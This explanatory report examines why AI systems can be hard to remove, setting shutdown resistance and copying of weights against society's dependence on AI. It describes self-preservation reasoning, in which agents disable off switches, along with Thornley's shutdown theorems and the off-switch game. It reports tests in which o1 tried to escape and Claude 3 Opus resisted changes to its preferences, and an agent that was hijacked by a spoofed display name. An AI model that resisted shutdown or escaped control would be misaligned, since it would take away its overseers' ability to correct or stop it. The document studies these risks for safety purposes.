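# Why an AI system can be hard to remove: its own behaviour and society's dependence on it

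## Two reasons a system can be hard to remove

Removing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means ending its use, either by stopping it or by replacing it with another system. This is often routine, and suppliers regularly retire models. It can be hard for two reasons: the system may do something, or have some property, that defeats attempts to stop it, or people may rely on it so heavily that they are unwilling or unable to do without it. Two invented cases each show one of these difficulties without the other.

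A student writes a small program that uses an AI model to find badly protected computers and copy itself onto them. The program does nothing useful, so nobody would miss it. Within a day the student regrets writing it, and the owners of the computers want it gone. But whenever an administrator wipes one machine, a copy on another reinstalls the program.

A hospital uses an AI system to assign beds, order drugs and draw up the night rota. Any manager can switch it off from a menu, and it will stop within a second and stay off. The managers suspect that it makes a few dangerous mistakes each month. But the clerks who used to do this work left years ago, the paper forms are gone, and nobody on the staff wants to try working a night without the system.

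A better off switch would solve the student's problem. The hospital already has a perfect one.

### What there is to remove

Switching off an AI system can mean several things, because the system has layers. The innermost layer is the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model, so deleting one copy achieves little while others exist. The developer of an open-weight model has published this file for anyone to download and run.

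Many users never handle a model's weights, because they use it through a hosted service that the supplier runs on its own machines and offers over the internet. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) explains that what these users get depends on the supplier's platform as well as on the model. The supplier decides which version a model's public name points to, how a router divides requests among submodels, which tools are active, and when to retire the model. It can therefore withdraw a model but keep using its name, or close the service without deleting the weights.

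An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps without a human involved. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. This makes some halts easier than they sound, because the program is ordinary software and its owner can cancel its passwords or cut its connection whatever the model writes. The separation also means an agent can be halted at several places. Perez, a law professor, lists six, usually controlled by different parties, and none of them stops everything.

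| Where the halt falls | Who usually controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Links to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The server running the program | That organisation or its cloud operator | The model, for its other users; the program, if it starts again elsewhere |
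| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program, with tool requests already under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern buying and not running them |
| The electricity supply | The utility or data centre | Effects in other systems; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

Even halting the agent at all six would not undo what it has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages and making payments.

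The service or agent is part of a workflow that also includes the prompts (written instructions to the model), the links to other software, the tests, and the habits of the staff. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, an organisation that changes provider may have to evaluate everything afresh, adapt core parts of its application, rebuild engineering routines and retrain people. Switching off the model leaves the rest of the workflow in place but without a part it depends on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. After one instance is stopped, others may still be running, and other people or programs may already have acted on its output.

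Stopping a system, replacing it and doing without it also have different requirements. Stopping it requires control over it. Replacing it requires another system that can do the work, and time to install and check it. Doing without it requires either people who still know how to do the work by hand or people who can manage if the work isn't done. The hospital can stop its system tonight and could perhaps replace it within a year, but it cannot do without one. People would gladly do without the student's program, so the only difficulty is stopping it.

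Removals also differ in how many users they affect. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, the model family made by the company Anthropic, concerned one customer's use, whereas a supplier that closes a hosted model ends everyone's use of that service at once.

### Resistance and dependence

Resistance means that a system is hard to remove because of what it does or is. For example, it might interfere with a shutdown or exist in copies that nobody can recall. The narrower term "shutdown resistance" refers to behaviour by which a model prevents or delays its own shutdown. Neither term implies feelings or a will to live. As Perez observes, a train also resists stopping, but only through its momentum. By contrast, a sufficiently capable agent could work out how its shutdown mechanism works and take steps to defeat it.

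Dependence makes a system hard to remove because people would suffer losses without it, even if the system does nothing except its job. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps its legal authority and physical access but finds it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

The closest established distinction is between active and passive loss of control. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), active loss of control means that AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making shutdown difficult. Passive loss of control means that people hand important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026)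 adds competitive pressure as a reason for handing over these decisions. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) find a similar range of concerns among researchers, some of whom worry about a sudden breakout from a developer's laboratory and others about a slow loss of human power as society comes to depend on AI.

The distinction between active and passive loss of control only partly matches the one between a system's own behaviour and society's dependence on it. Passive loss of control largely concerns whether people pay attention to a system and understand it, but the hospital might watch its system closely, know its exact error rate, and still be unable to give it up. Published weights are among the hardest things in computing to get back, but "active" is the wrong word for them because they involve no behaviour.

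Dependence can be on a product or on a function, and the remedies differ. Dependence on a product means relying on one particular model or supplier, and a good substitute ends it. Dependence on the function means relying on some AI to do the work, so it continues after a change of supplier. If one company's system is faulty, the hospital can switch to a rival's. If every system on the market makes the same kind of mistake, or a court forbids the use of AI for ordering drugs, the hospital needs clerks to do the work instead. A firm that can switch models every month without trouble may still be unable to work for a day without one.

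A switching cost is the one-off cost of moving from one system to another, including retraining, testing and certification. For AI models, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists conversation history that is hard to transfer between providers, links to other applications, libraries of prompts, and in-house tests tuned to one model's behaviour. The paper cites an estimate that shifting use towards open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the world's AI economy. It interprets this unclaimed money as a premium that users pay for reliability, integration and not having to migrate. The figure is surely too high as a measure of switching costs alone, since reliability is a real difference in quality. Some firms do switch, such as the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to the cheaper models of the Chinese company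 DeepSeek.

Users who do not switch can become locked in, meaning that they keep a system they would not choose if they were starting afresh. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) distinguishes three levels of lock-in: an organisation's software can be tied to a platform, its infrastructure to a provider, and its way of producing software to particular AI models. In each case, the organisation depends on a product. But an organisation that produces its software with AI agents for long enough may lose the ability to produce it any other way, and then it depends on the function as well.

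### Two tests

Real cases are less clear-cut than the hospital and the student's program. Two thought experiments, devised for this report, help sort them. Each changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

We can test whether resistance makes a system hard to remove by imagining an equally useful system that accepted removal. It would stop when someone with the right to shut it down told it to, stay off, and leave no copies out of reach. If this system would not be hard to remove, the cause is resistance.

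To test for dependence, we can imagine that the system stays the same but its users have an equally good substitute, free and available immediately. If the system would then no longer be hard to remove, the cause is dependence.

The student's program resists removal, but nobody depends on it, so nobody needs a substitute. The hospital depends on its system, although the system does not resist removal. The managers could switch it off this evening if they had an equally good replacement that was free and ready to use.

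It matters whether the person ordering a shutdown is entitled to do so, because a system that obeys anyone who asks is as easy to hijack as it is to remove. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Published weights are the first borderline case. Suppose a developer regrets releasing an open-weight model, and copies now sit on thousands of disks. The difficulty of removing it is a case of resistance, because it comes from what the system is, even though the files do nothing by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such a release as spreading irreversibly, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. If the developer could recall the copies, the difficulty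 would end, even if the model were just as useful. A free substitute would not end it, because it would draw away ordinary users but not someone who keeps the old model because its safeguards are gone.

Reliance on prompts tuned to one model's quirks also looks like resistance, since the quirks belong to the model. Firms that build products on a model spend a good deal of effort finding prompts that work well with it. Earlier research reviewed in *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that prompts moved to another model lose substantial accuracy unless they are optimised again. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which presents a method for changing models in commercial products, adds that a firm may judge a candidate unfairly by testing it with a prompt that suits its predecessor. These difficulties come from the firm's dependence on a product, because they would remain even if the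 old model were easier to remove, but would disappear if a substitute worked equally well with the existing prompts.

A replacement model counts as equal only if it performs as well as the old one in that firm's own use. *When the Model Retires* reviews other work reporting that a new model can match the old one on a public benchmark and still fail on particular items the old one got right, and that average scores hide such failures.

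People also grow attached to one model's manner, as some users did to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Here too, the model doesn't have to do anything to stay. Removing it is hard because of what its users would lose, so this is dependence on a product. It is less clear what would count as an equal substitute. Another model can probably supply a tone of voice that users miss, but if they miss that particular model, no competitor can replace it, and the test gives an answer only in principle. If the model had been urging its users to campaign for it, part of the difficulty would be resistance, because switching to an equally pleasant model that didn't urge them would remove that part.

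### When removal is worth attempting

Whether to attempt a removal is partly a matter of arithmetic, and a simple rule, also this reference's own, makes the arithmetic visible. Remove the system when

p × H × N > D + E

Here H is the expected harm per month of keeping the system, N is the number of months considered, and p is the chance that the attempt works. D is the loss to those who depend on the system, and E is the loss from forcing the stop. H, D and E must share a unit, such as millions of pounds or another measure of harm. The left side is the harm that an attempt can be expected to prevent. The right side is the loss from the attempt, which the rule includes in full whether or not the attempt works.

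E can be large even for a program that nobody wants. Perez describes, for example, how containing the computer worm Conficker, which began spreading in November 2008, involved a volunteer coalition of antivirus vendors, domain registries and registrars, and service providers. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Let H be 2 and N be 12, so keeping the system for a year does 24 units of harm. Case A resembles the hospital. The switch is certain to work and takes no effort to use, but the loss to dependants is 30 units. Case B resembles the student's program. Little would be lost by removing it, but the attempt takes a lot of effort and has a one-in-ten chance of success.

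| | p | D | E | Harm prevented | Price | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 30 | 0 | 24 | 30 | Keep |
| Case A with a fallback | 1 | 10 | 0 | 24 | 10 | Remove |
| Case B | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 4 | Keep |
| Case B with a better means of stopping | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 21.6 | 4 | Remove |
| Case B with a perfect fallback | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | Keep |

Both systems stay in place at first, although each does the same harm. A fallback is a tested way of carrying on without the system, either with another system or by hand. In case A, a fallback that cuts D from 30 to 10 changes the decision to removal. In case B, even with a perfect fallback, the disadvantages of removal would still outweigh the harm prevented. Raising p to 0.9 changes the decision in case B, but this remedy isn't available in case A because p is already 1.

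Both tests fit into the same rule. Imagining a system that accepts removal means setting p to 1 and E to 0, and imagining a free and equal substitute means setting D to 0. A system can fail both tests. For example, if case B's program had the hospital's dependants, p would be 0.1, D would be 30 and E would be 3. The comparison would be 24 against 30 if the program were perfectly obedient, and 2.4 against 3 if it had a perfect substitute. The system would stay in either case, and removing it would take both remedies together.

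One questionable assumption of the rule is that it counts all of D even when the attempt fails, though people may lose little if the system never stops. This doesn't change the result in case B, because counting D only when the attempt succeeds lowers the loss from 4 to 3.1, which is still more than 2.4.

Treating D as a single sum matters more. If the 30 units in case A are a switching cost, the hospital incurs them once, while the harm of keeping the system grows by 2 units a month, so removal becomes worthwhile over any period longer than 15 months. But if the hospital has no substitute and loses 2.5 units every month that it works by hand, the loss exceeds the harm over any period. Considering a longer period can therefore justify removal when the hospital depends on a particular product, but may not when it depends on the function.

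The rule also adds up gains and losses as if one person made the decision and bore all of them. Often, the people who decide are not the ones who bear the loss. In case A with its fallback, removing the system prevents a harm of 24 at a price of 10. If the hospital's managers bear only a quarter of the harm, because the rest falls on patients, but pay the full price from their budget, they weigh 6 against 10 and keep the system.

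Suppliers can err in the opposite direction, because a supplier that retires a model saves the expense of running it, while much of D falls on its customers. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* puts the retirement cycle for proprietary models at roughly 12 months. Each time, the makers of every product built on the old model must find a replacement and switch to it before the old model disappears.

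With agents, the decision to remove a system can be split among different parties. Perez points out that whoever has the legal authority to halt a system may lack the technical means, whoever is best placed to see the danger may have neither the authority nor the means, and whoever profits from the system may have no incentive to interrupt it. Even when the numbers strongly favour removal, there may be no one with both the ability and a reason to act.

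## The view that the system itself is the obstacle

A fallback is of little use if nobody can stop the system it was meant to replace. People who regard resistance as the main obstacle expect p, the chance that an attempt to remove an AI system works, to fall as these systems become more capable. They expect this partly because an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, and partly because a trained model is a file that is easy to copy, and it is hard to prove that every copy has been deleted.

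### From a goal to a reason to stay on

Omohundro (2008) made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a robot built only to play chess. Nobody programs it to fear death, but it can't play chess while it is off, so a plan that keeps it running serves its goal better than one that lets somebody unplug it. Omohundro expected such a robot to resist being turned off, and to break into other machines and copy itself there.

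Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such aim is to stay in operation, because an agent can often do more for a future goal if it is still running, even if its designers placed no value on its survival. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no drive to file a tax return, but they file one to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they do want. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, retells the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument, in which a robot sent for coffee disables its off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

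Some invented numbers show how the reasoning works. Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 1 and being stopped first at 0, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press its off switch. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. Disabling the switch takes time and effort, which subtracts 0.05, but makes success certain, so the expected value is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. An agent that picks the higher value disables the switch, even though its goal doesn't include survival. It would do so whenever the time and effort subtract less than 0.20, which is the chance of being stopped multiplied by the value it would lose. Locks and guards help by making the switch harder to disable, but a more capable agent may find a way around them that takes less effort.

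*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends earlier results of this kind to agents that observe only part of their surroundings. In its set-up, an agent receives a reward of 0 permanently once it is shut down, but a positive reward even in states that people consider catastrophic. An agent that maximises this reward therefore gains nothing by stopping, even in a catastrophe.

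### What indifference costs

The obvious repair is to make the agent value being stopped at 1, as much as finishing the task. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, more than the 0.95 from interfering with it. This removes the incentive to interfere, but also the incentive to work. Suppose the effort of doing the task reduces its value to the agent by 0.10. Finishing is then worth 0.90 and being stopped before starting is worth 1, so the agent does best by pressing its own switch or alarming somebody into pressing it.

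A value in between can avoid both problems. With these numbers, an agent that values a stop at between 0.65 and 0.90 works and leaves its switch intact, provided any press comes before the work begins. But if the agent finds a way to disable the switch at a loss of 0.01, the range shrinks to between 0.85 and 0.90. The range also moves whenever the task's worth changes, so no fixed value stays within it for long.

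A designer can instead adjust the agent's reward case by case, so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this technique and another, in which the agent acts as if it will never be shut down. In the example, that agent would treat the chance of being stopped as 0, so it would have no reason to spend 0.05 on preventing it. It would also not prepare for being stopped halfway through a job.

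Indifference is a weak kind of safety, because an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken off switch or report the fault. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wanted something stronger. In 2014, according to its post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, it proposed that researchers look for ways to make AI systems "corrigible", so that they reliably cooperate with their programmers even while their goals are still partly wrong.

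### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, says that a satisfactory agent must shut down when someone presses a button, never try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He is concerned with agents that know about the button and can interfere with it. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is not one of them, because it doesn't know that its operators could shut it down and can't prevent them from doing so. When Thornley writes that an agent "prefers" something, he is describing how it acts, which doesn't require it to have feelings.

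In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These options differ only in how likely they make a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what would follow if it stayed on, and to cause one if it prefers what would follow a press.

An agent could still have no preference either way, but the Second Theorem shows that such neutrality is rare in a useful agent. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can find from 0 to 5 facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. Suppose it is neutral between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. Because it prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, it must also prefer the long run with 3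 to the short run with 3. The same reasoning shows that it can be neutral between each short run and at most one long run, so it can be neutral about at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one, so it has a reason to influence the button.

The First Theorem assumes that interference requires no sacrifice, which is rarely true. The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes make a sacrifice in order to interfere. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, as a useful agent should, and that a further day without discoveries makes no difference to it. If it expects a shutdown tomorrow morning, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent will sacrifice more.

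The theorems rest on these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | All three |
| Transitivity | If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C | All three |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do or get next and uses the prediction in choosing now | First |
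| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Shifting probability between prospects it ranks as equal makes no difference to it | First |
| Better Chances | If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B | First |
| Completeness | It can compare any two prospects, and either prefers one or ranks them as exactly equal | Second and Third |
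| Pareto Indifference | It ranks two histories as equal if they match in achievement at every step and in the time of shutdown | Third |
| Patience | It will accept less now for enough more later | Third |

To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its button, we must be sure it breaks at least one of these conditions. Thornley finds no clear candidate for a condition that a useful agent could break with good effect. Training the agent to dislike tampering might not work, because an agent punished for blocking somebody's path to the button may learn only not to block paths. It could still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or create copies of itself that don't respond to it. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it has an unusually good opportunity.

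Thornley was exploring ways to break Completeness. An agent that ranks a long run and a short run as exactly equal will choose the long run if it contains one more fact. An agent that cannot compare the two will still have no preference, so the extra fact gives it no reason to touch the button.

### An agent unsure of what people want

Russell and three co-authors took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) by giving the agent a reason of its own to accept shutdown. The paper models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

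Suppose the robot believes there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own interests will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot benefits from a working switch because it learns from a press that the plan was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

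The robot stops deferring when it has more confidence in its own estimate than in the human's choice. Suppose, as a simplification, that the human chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is less than the 2 from acting at once when e exceeds 0.4. If the robot is 90% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10e, so the robot stops deferring when e exceeds 0.1. In both cases, the threshold is the probability that the robot's own best guess is wrong.

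The paper's own condition is more general. If the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it defers when

σ² × R > |μ| × C

Here C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. R is the average rate at which she becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value to her rises, which is a rough measure of her good sense. The right side is what the robot would expect to lose if presses of the off switch came at random. A confident robot has a small σ², and an erratic human has a small R, so either can make deferring the worse choice for the robot. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends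 on five statistics.

A robot that has no idea what people want isn't much help to them, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that as a robot becomes less sure, its usefulness falls more sharply if it has more actions to choose from.

The robot's uncertainty must also be of the right kind for it to accept shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which programmers' errors in specifying the possible rewards remove the robot's incentive to obey. People want an off switch largely to guard against such errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. The robot then sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, and letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make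 the robot defer less to the human.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A model can be impossible to recall even if it pursues no goals. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, explains why deleting a dangerous model might not be enough. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but a few are enough to run it. Authorities who can find the data centre where a developer trained a model may still be unable to find everyone who runs it.

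Training produces many copies of a model, because developers run many instances of the weights on different chips and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. Anyone who wants to prove the model gone must account for all of these and for any copy that was moved off-site earlier. An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is empty but can't rule out a copy on another disk. Even tamper-proof logs wouldn't prove that the model is gone, because someone might reconstruct the weights from physical side effects of the hardware's operation, and the developer could do this far more easily than an outsider. Barnett, who works at MIRI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

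Recall would be harder still if the model could acquire computing power, copy its weights to new servers, and adjust to challenges such as attempts at shutdown. Researchers call this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". Barnett cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, of extreme countermeasures that include high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

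MIRI combines the argument from goals with the possibility that a system could copy itself. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that presents MIRI's view, an AI system smarter than people would conceal its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running on stolen computers or in the data centre of a rogue state. Bostrom had already observed that software able to duplicate itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. Such a system might let its operators switch off one copy without resisting, so that copy's compliance would be weak evidence that the others would comply.

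The supplement also argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off systems that earn them money. That is a fair point, but it is a case of dependence, because it concerns what the companies would lose.

### Barnett's ratings

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the power to restrain AI development, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | What would have happened |
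|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less computing power for training; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases an autonomous model |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production; developers learn to train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI and the public supports it; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
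| Reversible | Developers evade hardware monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; nobody deters or punishes violations |

These ratings are a judgement. Barnett argues for them in prose and offers no measurements or scored set of past cases.

The best reason to consider autonomous models a greater obstacle to removal than dependence is that a recall has to be complete. If authorities destroy 999 copies out of 1,000, the last one can replace all the others. But dependence can be reduced gradually. Each clerk the hospital retrains makes a night without its system a little easier, and the system does nothing to undo the training.

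The comparison is of limited use, though, because Barnett's plan prohibits training runs above a certain size while letting people keep using existing AI systems, which also makes the plan cheaper. The "difficult" rating therefore covers people's reluctance to forgo further progress and general public enthusiasm for AI. Barnett doesn't rate the difficulty of removing systems already in daily use, which could be much harder.

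The rating for autonomous models applies to future systems that can sustain themselves, and Barnett accepts that some might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm. The rating measures how hard a release would be to undo, but not how likely one is, and a government choosing where to spend its effort needs to know both. Barnett also says there are no clear points of no return, so a government may learn that it has passed one only afterwards.

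### Do real systems have such goals?

The argument from goals applies only to systems that behave as though they have goals, and today's language models may not hold a goal for long. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow questions whether an intelligent system must have desires, since it could perhaps play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. For the sake of argument, he grants that a superintelligent agent would have desires, drawn at random from all possible ones. Even then, he finds no general bias towards self-preservation, though he does find weaker biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later.

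Part of his objection is that something can be useful but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time. In the worked example, too, an agent leaves its switch alone if the downside of disabling it exceeds 0.20. This is a sound reply to the claim that nearly every possible agent would resist shutdown, but it is less reassuring about the agents companies build, because their desires wouldn't be random. Customers pay for agents that finish tasks, and an agent that puts a high value on finishing has something to lose from a shutdown.

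The formal results also describe idealised agents. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled Omohundro's argument mathematically and claimed that it was right "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". A language model whose choices change with the wording of its prompt lacks the stable preferences that Thornley's theorems assume, so the theorems do not apply to it, but it may still sometimes interfere with its off switch. Developers also have commercial reasons to make agents more discriminating and more patient, the two qualities that Thornley finds in tension with accepting shutdown.

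Some kinds of resistance to shutdown require a longer-lasting goal than others. The coffee robot needs its goal only until the coffee arrives, and an agent that keeps to one task for an hour could resist shutdown for that hour. The system in MIRI's account, which hides its plans until it can escape, needs a goal that lasts from one task to the next. Evidence of resistance within a single task is therefore only weak evidence of resistance across tasks. In one set of tests that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, OpenAI's model o1 tried to escape in a small percentage of cases after it was strongly prompted to achieve its goal at all costs.

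Researchers also disagree about how much we can learn from present models. Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences in 2024, and MIRI believes well-informed people had predicted this in the 2000s. A reader replying to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected to the argument that contrary evidence from language models can be dismissed because the theory concerns only superintelligence. The objection is fair, because if resistance in today's models supports the theory, cooperation must count against it, at least a little.

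The argument from copying doesn't depend on how this dispute ends, because a model without goals is just as hard to recall.

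## The view that dependence is the obstacle

Research on off switches doesn't help the hospital's managers, because their system already stops when they tell it to. People who think dependence is the main obstacle expect most AI systems to be like the hospital's. They expect D, the loss to those who rely on a system, to grow with use until it exceeds the harm that removal would prevent. An obedient and reliable system may be harder to give up than a troublesome one, because people trust it with more of their work.

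### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument is older than modern AI. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, argued that this seldom happens. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see both problems but found change very difficult.

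Collingridge attributed this difficulty mainly to interdependence. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. The hospital's system sends orders to a pharmacy's software, which schedules deliveries, and a warehouse plans its shifts around those deliveries. Anyone who removes the hospital's system has to deal with the effects on the pharmacy, the deliveries and the warehouse. In his case studies, Collingridge also attributed the inflexibility of mature technologies to competition, long lead times and large scale.

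The historian Thomas Hughes called a similar pattern "technological momentum". Society shapes a young technology, but as the technology matures, the organisations and habits built around it increasingly shape society.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help. A legislator in 1908 faced ignorance, because he couldn't even list the possible results, whereas a roulette player faces risk, because she knows every possible result and its odds. Collingridge advised people facing ignorance to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake should be quick and cheap to discover, and the harm it does should be small and easy to eliminate. He called such decisions "corrigible", the word that AI researchers later applied to systems that accept correction. He accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive.

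Croy objects that nobody can tell how much to spend on such precautions. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee air pollution, they couldn't estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The hospital has the same problem. Suppose keeping a fallback ready costs 6 units a year and reduces the loss from removal from 30 to 10. Let q be the chance that the system does 24 units of harm in a year. Without the fallback, the hospital would put up with the harm rather than lose 30, so its expected loss is 24q. With the fallback, it would remove the system if the harm occurred, so its expected loss is 6 + 10q. The fallback is worth keeping only if q is above about 0.43, and Collingridge says nobody knows q at the start.

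Croy's own position is more moderate. Knowledge comes by degrees, and people could predict much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908. He would have developers pursue some easily corrected options, without insisting that every technology be easy to correct. That seems right for AI, and his objection is also weaker against dependence than against pollution. The hospital mostly has to know how long it could manage without the system, and it can begin to find out by switching the system off for an hour on a quiet night. It doesn't have to predict which fault will make it want to remove the system, though it can still only guess how likely it is to need the fallback.

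### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed a more exact account of how users come to keep a technology. In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half do the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value, perhaps because there are more people to ask for help.

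At first everyone picks their favourite. Suppose the first three people all happen to favour A. To someone who favours B, A is now worth 8 + 3 = 11 and B is worth 10, so she chooses A as well. Once A leads by more than two adopters, everyone chooses it, and each choice lengthens the lead. If the two kinds of people arrive in random order, one technology gets such a lead after nine choices on average, and which one it is depends on who happened to come early.

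Suppose A now has 20 users and B has none, and engineers make B worth 5 more to everybody. A newcomer who favours B still gets 8 + 20 = 28 from A and only 15 from B. If all 20 users moved to B together, each would gain 3 or 7, but anyone who moved alone would lose.

The economist Paul David's famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. It survived even though supporters of a rival layout claimed theirs was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that harmful lock-in is rarer than such stories suggest, and disputed the evidence that the rival keyboard was better.

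The model shows why the word "harmful" matters. If moving to the improved B has a switching cost of 8 for each user, nobody should move, because nobody gains more than 7. The users are locked in, since they would choose B if they were starting fresh, but they are not making a mistake. A firm is in the same position if it keeps a slightly inferior AI model because retesting everything would cost more than the improvement is worth. This reply is less reassuring when A harms people who don't use it. The gains of 3 and 7 leave out that harm, which is often the reason for wanting an AI system removed.

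Lock-in can also end when somebody makes everyone switch together. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory helped one of them replace the rest. In Britain, Parliament settled the dispute between gauges with an Act in 1846.

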